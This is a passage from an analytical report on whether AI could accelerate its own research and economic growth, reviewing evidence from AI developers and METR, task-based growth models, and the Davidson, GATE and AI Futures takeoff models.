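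The manufacturing figure is a poor guide to AI research, but Davidson's alternative rests mainly on his own judgement of how fast progress could go. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Whitfill suggests that the elasticity might fall over time, in which case progress would accelerate for a while and then slow down. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill propose more direct tests, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress.

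### What AI has contributed so far

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to search for better algorithms. According to Google, its discoveries cut the time needed to train a large language model by 1 per cent. The saving applies to every future training run and has much the same effect as owning 1 per cent more chips. But when algorithms improve threefold a year, the field makes that much progress in about three days.

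The AlphaEvolve figure measures better use of existing chips. If AI were already making chip development much faster, performance per dollar should be starting to rise above its old trend, but it has not clearly done so. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because chips designed with the latest AI have not yet reached the market. A chip company could provide a better test by publishing its design times and performance per transistor, with and without AI.

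AI developers have published many more figures about software research:

| Developers' own measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about 8-fold between 2024 and mid-2026 |
| Anthropic researchers' estimate of their productivity gain | About 4-fold |
| How often Anthropic's AI made better research decisions than people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 |
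| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months |
| Daily spending on coding agents by OpenAI's median researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August |

Cunningham and colleagues collected the first four, two of them from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, describes the OpenAI chart behind the last. The spending and compute figures show that researchers find the agents useful, but these figures measure what goes into research rather than the progress it makes. Lines of code are not much better, because an engineer can write eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress.

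Outside evidence suggests smaller gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2-fold, but METR's experiment a year earlier had found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimates that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. AI agents had made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 of compute each to improve on a record from March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 would pay for a gain of about 4 per cent.

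### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combine the evidence on software into one condition. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

**returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1**

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. In past data, each doubling of effective compute added about 4.5 points. If returns to research are 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, which also adds about 4.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, that gain must in turn double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

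The actual response seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised it by about 9 per cent (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

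The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also describes human tasks, while research needs compute as well. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent a point.

But the average may not show a recent rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency, or output per unit of compute, on those tasks. A large improvement in efficiency adds little to research when AI can do only a few tasks, but much more once it can do most of them. If the first ten of the 16 points raised productivity by half and the last six accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent response would be just above the threshold.

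The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold a year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and research inputs still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent would be enough. At 1.7-fold a year, the low end of the range for algorithmic progress given earlier, the threshold would be about 32 per cent.

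In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation gives reasonable grounds to doubt that one has already begun, but is little help in predicting next year. The speed of progress is also an unreliable sign of whether AI is amplifying its own progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that AI can improve quickly without such amplification, for instance because spending is rising, and that amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by reporting how much of their research budget goes on running AI systems that do research, and how much more research gets done with each new model.

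An acceleration might also be limited to certain kinds of work. AI learns fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster, and those skills are enough to sustain the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve rapidly at such tasks while remaining much weaker at the less well-defined work that makes up most of the economy.

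## How much would machine intelligence raise economic growth?

Estimates of AI's effect on economic growth run from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to a world economy that doubles every 18 months. Most economists who make these estimates use the same kind of model, in which output combines many tasks and machines take over some of them. They disagree about how much of the work machines will do and whether the work left to people will limit output.

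### Output as a combination of tasks

When machines speed up some tasks, the others still limit output, as in the earlier example of a product that needs ten tasks in fixed proportions. This limit is weaker when firms can partly replace scarce tasks with cheap ones.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between the economy's tasks is one half. Machines then make some of the tasks *A* times as productive, and everything else stays the same:

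**output = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*A*)**

Output is measured relative to its starting level, and *s* is the automated tasks' initial share of total costs. If *s* is 0.5 and *A* is 10, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82 times its starting level.

| Initial share of automated tasks | Twice as productive | Ten times | Without limit | Without limit, and displaced workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
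| 20% | 1.11× | 1.22× | 1.25× | 1.56× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.82× | 2× | 4× |
| 90% | 1.82× | 5.3× | 10× | 100× |

Even infinite productivity in half of all tasks only doubles output. As the automated tasks get cheaper, they become a smaller part of the economy. If their productivity rises tenfold, tasks that began as 50 per cent of costs fall to 9 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.55), so further improvement raises output much less.

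The last column assumes that people and equipment freed by automation do the remaining tasks equally well. This is optimistic, since few accountants could immediately work well as nurses. But assuming that they all stay idle is too pessimistic, and the two assumptions give very different results.

### Weak links

Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, to shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution is below one), so the tasks that still need people limit total output.

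"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" shows that automation can continue indefinitely without speeding up growth. In the paper's example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, but what they make keeps getting cheaper. The two effects balance, so growth stays steady and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income while doing a shrinking share of the tasks. This could explain why growth has not kept accelerating through 200 years of automation.

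The model also shows how much growth automation produces. If capital's share of income is steady,

**growth in output per worker = yearly fraction of human tasks automated ÷ (1 − elasticity)**

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that American businesses have automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. With their elasticity of 0.3, this implies growth of 2.4 per cent a year (1.7 ÷ 0.7), enough to account for all labour productivity growth over the period. They calculate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 per cent of its TFP growth, even if machines had improved as fast as they did.

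The estimate of 1.7 per cent is the weakest part of this history. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. They report that if the true rate is half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve at a task than people do falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Most of the finding would then disappear.

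### What if cognitive work became free?

Software makes up about 2 per cent of US output. If AI made it infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 2 per cent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent with an elasticity of 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti make the same calculation for all the work someone could do remotely on a computer, which they value at a third of output, or half of labour income. The middle column below follows their formula. The last column adds the assumption that the displaced workers double the workforce on the remaining human tasks and are as good at them as the people already doing them.

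| Elasticity between tasks | Rise in output if displaced workers stay idle | Rise in output if they move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 368% |

The growth estimate depends most on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 because studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour find values between about 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower. They also point out that the share of US business income going to computers fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If the elasticity were above one, that share should have risen.

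This is good evidence about ordinary computers. But the share rose during the late 1990s, when firms were finding new uses for computers, and AI could bring another such period.

A low elasticity limits growth only while some essential tasks still need people. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. On this view, the gains are still large, but they come late.

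### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which research consists of tasks that machines can take over. Automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation.

In one simulation, machines keep improving as fast as they have across US business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than without any acceleration. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 per cent of tasks always do, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks.

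The slow simulation is close to the threshold for explosive growth. Growth in the model explodes if the feedback from output to ideas and back to output is stronger than one, and in this simulation it is 0.95. Growth would eventually reach 19 per cent a year, but that would take centuries. The fast simulation overstates growth from the start, at 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual US rate.

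The results have also changed between drafts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an earlier draft, in which output was only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the fastest scenario had growth of 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

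### When machines can replace almost everyone

With an elasticity of exactly one, the remaining human tasks no longer put a ceiling on output. Aghion and colleagues describe a model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which

**growth in output per worker = growth in technology ÷ (1 − share of automated tasks)**

If technology improves 1 per cent a year, growth is 1.5 per cent when machines do a third of the work and 10 per cent when they do 90 per cent of it. More automation raises output, and some of that output goes into more machines.

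If machines can do everything, as Korinek assumes, the economy grows as fast as it can build them:

**growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − depreciation**

Today each dollar of capital supports about 33 cents of output a year. If the world invests 25 per cent of its output and capital loses 5 per cent of its value a year, growth is about 3 per cent. If a $50,000 machine did $50,000 of work a year and lost a fifth of its value annually, and its owners invested half of what it produced, growth would be 30 per cent. Better chips would raise growth further by increasing the work each dollar buys.

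In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect growth in a fully automated economy to rise towards the growth rate of compute, which they put at 20 to 30 per cent a year. They assume that investors will supply enough energy and other equipment to keep up with compute.

### Hanson's model

Robin Hanson modelled how falling computer prices would affect an economy with machine intelligence. He announced the model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) and set it out in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In the model, production uses human labour, computers and other capital, with an elasticity of one between them. Computers at first only help workers, but once intelligent machines are cheap enough, they replace workers one for one.

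Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which means computing per dollar rises 41 per cent a year. Output grows by 4.3 per cent a year before machines replace workers and by 45 per cent afterwards. Putting other rates of chip progress into his equation shows how much of the acceleration comes from chips:

| Yearly rise in computing per dollar | Growth before machines replace workers | Growth afterwards |
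|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| 24% | 3.8% | 30% |
| 41% | 4.3% | 45% |
| 49% | 4.5% | 51% |

(The growth rates are continuously compounded.)

Replacing every worker with machines would raise economic growth by less than one and a half percentage points if chips stopped improving. If chips keep improving, each year's spending buys many more machine workers than the previous year's did.

In Hanson's model, if jobs that only people can do account for 5 per cent of income, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In a weak-link economy, a similar set of jobs would eventually slow growth to the rate at which people get better at them. The difference comes almost entirely from the elasticity of substitution, which is one in Hanson's model.

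The most doubtful assumption in Hanson's model is that the price of an artificial worker falls as fast as the price of a computer. A machine that repairs pipes also needs motors, joints and batteries. As its chips get cheaper, those parts make up a growing share of its cost, and their price limits how fast the machine population can grow. Hanson also assumes that firms can build any number of machines instantly, but chip factories and power stations take years to build.

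A version in which costs fall with production experience, as in Wright's law, is even more sensitive to human labour's weight in production. When that weight falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model no longer has a steady growth rate. Measurements of real economies are not precise enough for this version to give a usable forecast.

### Scenarios and objections

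Growth can also look ordinary for some time before full automation. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be and automation is slow enough, people always have work and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, wages collapse when machines reach it. Wages may fall earlier if automation displaces workers faster than firms build the capital to employ them elsewhere. Rising wages therefore don't show which path the economy is on.

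In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for explosive growth and found three main arguments. AI workers could restore the loop in which more output leads to more researchers and more ideas, the number of AI workers could grow very quickly, and automating much of the economy in a short time could produce one huge jump in output.

The third argument holds even with weak links. With an elasticity of one half and nearly free machine work, output is 1.25 times its original level when machines do 20 per cent of the work and ten times when they do 90 per cent. If machines went from 20 to 90 per cent in a decade, output would grow by 23 per cent a year. Growth would then slow, but the economy would be eight times as large as at the start of the decade.

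Erdil and Besiroglu also assessed nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, add that explosive growth might last only until land, energy or some other input became scarce. Such a limit rules out infinite output, but growth could still be very fast for years before output reached it.

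### What compute costs and what people earn

A firm will automate a task only if the compute costs less than the worker. Suppose a task takes a worker an hour and costs $40. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, so automating the task saves money if the AI needs fewer than 20 chip-hours. If performance per dollar rises 31-fold in ten years and rents eventually follow, automation will save money even if the task would need nearly 620 hours on today's chip. A chip shortage delays this by raising rents, as happened in 2026.

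In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough compute, and the supply of compute keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live entertainment may not be.

AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, while people keep some supplementary work that is not worth the cost of the compute. From then on, compute and people contribute to output separately, and output grows at the same rate as compute.

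Employers would not pay a person more than it costs to do the same work with compute, so that cost caps wages. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵, so at $2 an hour per chip, replacing a whole brain would cost between $20 and $2,000 an hour. The cap may be much lower, since a job rarely needs everything a brain does.

Restrepo expects the value of compute to fall at first and then settle at a constant level, so wages stop growing but don't vanish. Total wages stay at least as high as before AI, because workers could always keep producing among themselves in the old way. In Hanson's model, wages keep falling with computer prices, by about 29 per cent a year. The results differ because Restrepo and Hanson make different assumptions about whether anything besides compute and labour is scarce. Restrepo acknowledges that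 total wages could fall below their pre-AI level if the old way of producing has to compete with AI for land or energy.

Labour's share of income falls towards zero in either case. In Restrepo's model, it is at most human brains' share of the total computing power of people and machines. If each brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the world's 8 billion people have about 3,600 times the computing power of the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Machines would catch up in nine years if their total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, and in 17 years if it grew 1.6-fold. At 10¹⁸ operations per brain, they would need 14 and 27 years at the same growth rates. These estimates cover only hardware, and AI would also have to be able to do the work.

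When AI also does research, growth in Restrepo's model is 1 + 1/β times the growth rate of compute. The US estimate of β is 3.4, so research by AI would make growth about 30 per cent faster, without an explosion. But he takes compute growth as given, which leaves out the feedback from AI to chips described earlier.

### Why the estimates differ

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI over the following ten years. Jones and Tonetti put his result at less than 0.1 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data and estimated 0.7 points.

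His method is to multiply the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average saving on that work. It gives nearly the same answer as the task equation when the savings are small. If machines make a task *A* times as productive, the saving is 1 − 1/*A*, and the equation becomes

**output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of work × average saving)**

The next table puts illustrative figures into it.

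| Share of work affected within ten years | Average saving | Rise in output over ten years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 20% | 15% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 35% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 430% | 18% |

The top row gives a result about the size of Acemoglu's, and the middle row gives one similar to Aghion and Bunel's. The bottom row uses the same economic theory but assumes AI that does most jobs cheaply. The small estimates are therefore a reasonable guide to a decade in which AI helps with some office work, but they are almost no use for predicting the effect of machines that can replace most workers, which Acemoglu was not trying to forecast.

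The table leaves out AI's effect on research. Cheaper customer service raises output once, but if AI produces new ideas, technology can improve faster each year. In *What AI means for growth and jobs*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel disagree with economists who predict only moderate productivity gains, and stress that AI can automate the production of ideas as well as goods.

This effect depends on the returns to research, which are about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole. If AI raised cumulative research effort tenfold, TFP would roughly double (10^0.3 ≈ 2). Over a decade, that would add 7 percentage points to annual growth, a hundred times Acemoglu's estimate. Over 50 years, it would add 1.4 points to annual growth. Research also has weak links, such as clinical trials and experiments that take time, so the slower case is more plausible unless AI can also run the laboratories.

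### Which evidence would favour each view?

The pace of automation is the most useful measure. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 10 per cent a year requires machines to take over about 7 per cent of the remaining human work every year, four times the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for the past. Growth of 30 per cent a year requires them to take over 21 per cent, which would halve the remaining human work about every three years. Regular surveys of what workers do could detect either pace of automation well before output exploded.

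We can test the smaller estimates against TFP growth. It has averaged 0.65 per cent a year in the United States since 1997, so an extra 0.1 percentage points would be indistinguishable from normal variation, while an extra 0.7 would more than double it. Several years of growth well above 1 per cent, spread across industries that use AI, would be strong evidence against Acemoglu's figure. Slow growth would be weaker evidence against the large estimates, because in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, an economy that will automate everything and one that never will look the same for 75 years.

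If tasks that still need people limit output, services such as nursing and home repairs should become more expensive relative to other things, and displaced workers should move into those jobs. Customers should also spend a smaller share of their income on AI as it gets cheaper. If that share grows while the price of a given capability falls, AI is spreading to new tasks faster than it is making old ones cheaper. Customer spending on AI services is a better measure of this than investment in data centres, which also reflects hopes about the future.

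Progress in robotics could show which of the two views is right sooner than progress in language models. Jones and Tonetti estimate that about half of labour income pays for work that nobody can do remotely. If robots that can do this work get cheaper by 30 per cent a year, as chips do, Hanson's model becomes much more believable. If their prices fall by only a few per cent a year, physical work will probably remain a weak link long after office work is automated.

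## What do models that combine chips, research and the economy predict?

Cotra's model of AI timelines assumes that AI does nothing to speed up its own development before it becomes transformative. Three later models drop that assumption. In each, AI that can do part of the work helps pay for better AI or does some of the research itself. Davidson described the first in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* in 2023. Epoch AI released GATE in 2025, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a new model at the end of that year.

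### Davidson's model, one year at a time

Each simulated year follows the same cycle. Investors pay for chips and for research on chips and software. The research raises the chips' performance per dollar and makes algorithms more efficient. The effective compute of the largest training run is its budget multiplied by performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. This determines how many cognitive tasks AI can do. AI does those tasks, which raises world output and funds more chips. AI also does part of the research, which speeds up progress the next year.

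In the Open Philanthropy report that sets out the model, Davidson makes two guesses about the compute needed to train AI with 2020 methods. AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP, a figure based on Cotra's biological anchors. AI able to do 20 per cent of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10³² FLOP. Davidson calls the 10,000-fold difference the effective FLOP gap, and the time needed to cross it the takeoff.

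He admits that his evidence for the size of the gap is thin. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, or about five factors of ten. Comparing human brains suggests a smaller gap. A brain 10 per cent larger is associated with about five extra IQ points, so one ten times larger would add about 120, and a model ten times larger needs roughly 100 times the training compute. He settles on four factors of ten and considers anything from one to eight plausible.

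The speed of crossing depends on investment. Davidson expects investors to "wake up" to AI's economic potential once it can do about 6 per cent of tasks (a footnote gives 3 per cent), and spending to grow faster after that. The table converts his continuously compounded growth rates into factors of ten.

| What grows after investors wake up | Growth per year | Factors of ten per year |
|---|---|---|
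| Share of the world's AI chips used for the largest run | 72% | 0.31 |
| World spending on AI chips | 23% | 0.10 |
| Performance per dollar | 23% | 0.10 |
| Algorithmic progress | 31% | 0.13 |
| **Effective compute of the largest run** | **149%** | **0.65** |

The first row soon stops contributing, because one training run can use only a limited share of the world's chips. Davidson's own totals are slightly higher, at 0.7 factors of ten a year at first and 0.4 later. At an average of 0.5 a year, closing a gap of four factors of ten takes eight years.

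That figure leaves out any help from AI. Suppose this help makes the speed of progress inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still have to do, so progress is twice as fast when half the tasks remain. Without AI's help, automating the last 80 per cent of tasks takes 0.8 units of time. With it, the time is the area under a straight line from 0 to 0.8, or 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32. That is 2.5 times faster, and Davidson's full simulation gives the same ratio. Other delays, such as preparing factories for new chips, lengthen the takeoff from eight years to 12, and AI's help then shortens it to five.

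Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year when AI could do all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Length of takeoff | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |

The median date is ten years earlier than Cotra's method gives for almost the same compute requirement. Davidson attributes about six of those years to AI speeding up research and output before it can do everything, and about two to larger budgets. A wider gap between the compute needed for useful AI and for full automation slows the takeoff but brings full automation forward, because useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to help.

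Chips improve at close to their usual pace for most of the simulated period. Five years before full automation, performance per dollar doubles every 2.7 years in the median simulation. Two years before, it doubles every 1.2 years, and one year before, every four months. If the model is right, normal chip progress today is no evidence that full automation is more than a few years away.

Davidson has since become less confident that software research alone could sustain an acceleration for a while once AI did all the work. He gave this a 65 per cent chance in 2023, and in 2025 he and his colleagues gave a similar possibility a 50 per cent chance. Cotra shortened her timeline in 2022, but the 2043 median is still based on her older distribution of compute requirements. When Davidson lowered the median requirement to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved to 2034 and the takeoff shortened to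 1.7 years.

### GATE

Davidson set rules for how spending would grow, whereas in *GATE* an imaginary planner chooses the spending. The planner divides each year's world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research, aiming for the highest possible consumption over the long run. The planner also divides compute between training new models and running existing ones.

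The first of the model's three modules converts this spending into effective compute. Research improves chips and software, but each dollar helps less than in Davidson's model. On the default inputs, each doubling of cumulative research spending eventually yields about 1.8 doublings of chip performance per dollar and 0.4 doublings of software efficiency, compared with his 5 and 1.25. Progress also slows on the way to a ceiling, which for chips is 100,000 times the performance per dollar of an H100. When chips are halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, they improve at half the speed they otherwise would.

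Building chips quickly costs extra, because factories and their suppliers can't expand at once. On the default settings, the average price of new chips is multiplied by

**((1 + 2*x*)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8*x***

where *x* is the year's new chips as a fraction of the existing stock. Adding 30 per cent to the stock, just enough to replace the chips that wear out, costs 2.3 times the basic price. Doubling the stock in a year costs ten times the basic price for every chip, before replacing any old ones.

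The automation module then uses effective compute to set the share of tasks AI can do. By default, full automation takes 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, and automation beyond today's level begins about six orders of magnitude lower. Between those points, each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 per cent of all tasks. Running a model for longer can reduce the training compute needed by up to 2.5 orders of magnitude, so new automation starts with a training run of about 10²⁸ FLOP, only 20 times the largest known run.

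GATE's default of 10³⁶·⁵, which Epoch AI took from Cotra, is probably too high even if Cotra was right. Cotra counted compute used with 2020 methods, but GATE measures effective compute against 2025 methods. Algorithmic progress of 1.7- to 3-fold a year would have cut the requirement by a factor of 14 to 240 over those five years.

The economic module combines the work of people, AI and ordinary capital into world output, and the planner decides how to spend it. Because AI can eventually do every task, the planner can buy more labour by buying more chips. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 23 per cent of world output. That is 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* pointed out that the world economy grows by 23 per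 cent in 2027 in the same default scenario.

Epoch AI doesn't present these numbers as forecasts. Its *Announcing GATE* calls it unrealistic that the model immediately puts a fifth of world output into AI. This happens partly because AI in the model can replace workers without robots or other equipment, even in physical jobs. The planner also knows in advance how much compute automation will take, while real investors have to guess and might lose everything. Even when an optional setting makes the planner uncertain whether full automation is possible, AI can still absorb more than a fifth of output, according to Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025*.

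GATE also assumes no technological progress outside AI, which makes its growth too slow, and unlimited training data, which probably makes its automation too fast. It also leaves out the time data takes to travel between chips, which may keep very large training runs from using all their chips. Epoch AI cites research that found this could become a severe limit somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP, the range where much of the model's early automation takes place.

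### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach particular milestones and leaves out the wider economy. The main milestones are an automated coder, which could take over all coding, and superintelligence, which would be much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. The group published an earlier model with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI advances very fast. The new model forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier one did, largely because the modellers now expect AI to speed up research less before that point.

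The model starts from time horizons, the lengths of task that AI can complete. As effective training compute grows, horizons lengthen until AI can automate coding, and AI then speeds up the research that leads to later milestones. The growth of compute comes from a separate forecast, so the model doesn't simulate chip prices, factories or investors. It accounts for a chip shortage only if that forecast already includes one.

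The date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less compute than the one before. In this example, the horizon starts at 16 hours, the first doubling takes four months, and effective compute grows steadily:

| Compute needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time to reach tasks of 2,000 hours (one working year) | Time to reach tasks of 500,000 hours |
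|---|---|---|
| 10% less | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| The same | 2.3 years | 5 years |
| 10% more | 3.2 years | 10.6 years |

If each doubling takes 10 per cent less compute, the horizon becomes infinite after three years and four months. We can't tell from past data which row is right, because the three curves look much the same over a few doublings.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this one input could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In a discussion with the blogger titotal, who had criticised the model behind *AI 2027*, a reader set the input so that every doubling takes the same amount of compute, and got a date of 2042.

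The forecast of chip supply matters most if the automated coder arrives late. Training compute has been growing 5-fold a year, but it would grow only about 1.6-fold a year once spending could no longer outgrow the economy, perhaps around 2030. Even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the logarithm of effective compute would then grow about half as fast as it does now, and each remaining doubling of the horizon would take about twice as long. A forecast in the 2040s therefore needs assumptions about chip supply for more than a decade after this slowdown begins, which a forecast of 2028 does not need because it falls before the slowdown.

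### The three models compared

| | Davidson (2023) | GATE (2025) | AI Futures (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip prices | Fall as chip research accumulates | The same, but with a premium for fast expansion | Part of the compute forecast |
| Chip research | People at first, then increasingly AI | Depends on the money spent | Not modelled separately |
| Factory capacity | Limits growth in chip spending; new chips arrive after a delay | Sets the premium for fast expansion | Part of the compute forecast |
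| Investment | Fixed growth rates, faster after investors wake up | Chosen by the planner | Part of the compute forecast |
| Software | People at first, then increasingly AI | Depends on the money spent | People at first, then increasingly AI |
| Main bottlenecks | Tasks AI can't do, equipment, compute for experiments | Tasks AI can't do, chip supply, waste heat | Compute for experiments |

Only Davidson's model includes AI doing chip research. In GATE, AI helps with research only indirectly, by making the world richer. Installed chips in GATE benefit from software gains but not hardware gains, a distinction that the economist Ben Golub singled out as realistic in an outside review.

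### How much do the chip assumptions matter?

Davidson's average speed of 0.5 factors of ten a year gives a rough way to compare the assumptions. The next table uses his spending forecasts for the ten years after investors wake up, and this report's earlier ranges for the other inputs.

| Assumption | Range | Difference in factors of ten | Difference in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required compute | 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 | 12 years |
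| Returns to software research | 0.5 to 2 | 1.6 | 3 years |
| Growth in chip performance per dollar | 24% to 49% a year | 0.8 | 1.6 years |
| Returns to chip research | 3 to 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 years |

The calculation leaves out the feedback from AI to research, but Davidson's full simulation gives a similar answer for required compute. It puts full automation in 2038 if the requirement is 10³³ FLOP and in 2050 if it is 10³⁹. For the second run he also widened the gap from three factors of ten to six, which makes the 2050 date earlier than it would otherwise be. The last two rows describe largely the same uncertainty, so adding their effects together would count much of it twice.

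Returns to chip research matter so little partly because new research takes years to add much to the total. Davidson expects annual spending on chip research to grow by 17 per cent a year once investors recognise AI's potential, compared with about 5 per cent before. But decades of past research make up most of the cumulative total, so its growth rate takes eight years to rise from 5 to 10 per cent.

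Davidson ranked the inputs by their effect on the length of takeoff. Required compute came first and the size of the gap second, followed by how much researchers get in one another's way and the returns to software research. He did not include returns to chip research among the seven inputs he listed.

While AI can do only part of the work, its effect on output can depend heavily on how easily tasks substitute for one another. GATE allows elasticities of substitution from 0.17 to 0.83. If AI does half of all tasks at almost no cost and people move to the other half, output can rise at most 2.3-fold at the low end of that range and 64-fold at the high end. The same calculation applies to research. Davidson assumed an elasticity of about two-thirds, which gives a maximum eightfold rise.

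In these models, the number of chips the world can make therefore matters more than how fast chips get cheaper, which is a minor issue. A large rise in spending brings more compute only if factories can supply the chips.

### What has happened since

Investors have woken up, and everything Davidson expected to grow has grown faster than he assumed:

| Yearly growth | Davidson's assumption | What happened |
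|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | 26% | 3.1-fold in 2024, 1.6-fold in 2025 |
| Performance per dollar | 26% | 41% to 49% |
| Algorithmic progress | 36% | 70% to 200% |

Using the real growth rates with Davidson's original compute requirements gives much earlier dates. The largest known training run, Grok 4, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, equivalent to between 7 × 10²⁷ and 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If the largest runs keep growing 5-fold a year and algorithms keep improving, then between 2028 and 2030 they will reach the equivalent of 10³² FLOP, Davidson's requirement for AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks. His best-guess simulation reached that level in about 2039. If compute grows only 1.6-fold a year after 2030, full automation follows between 2032 and 2039, even without any help from AI.

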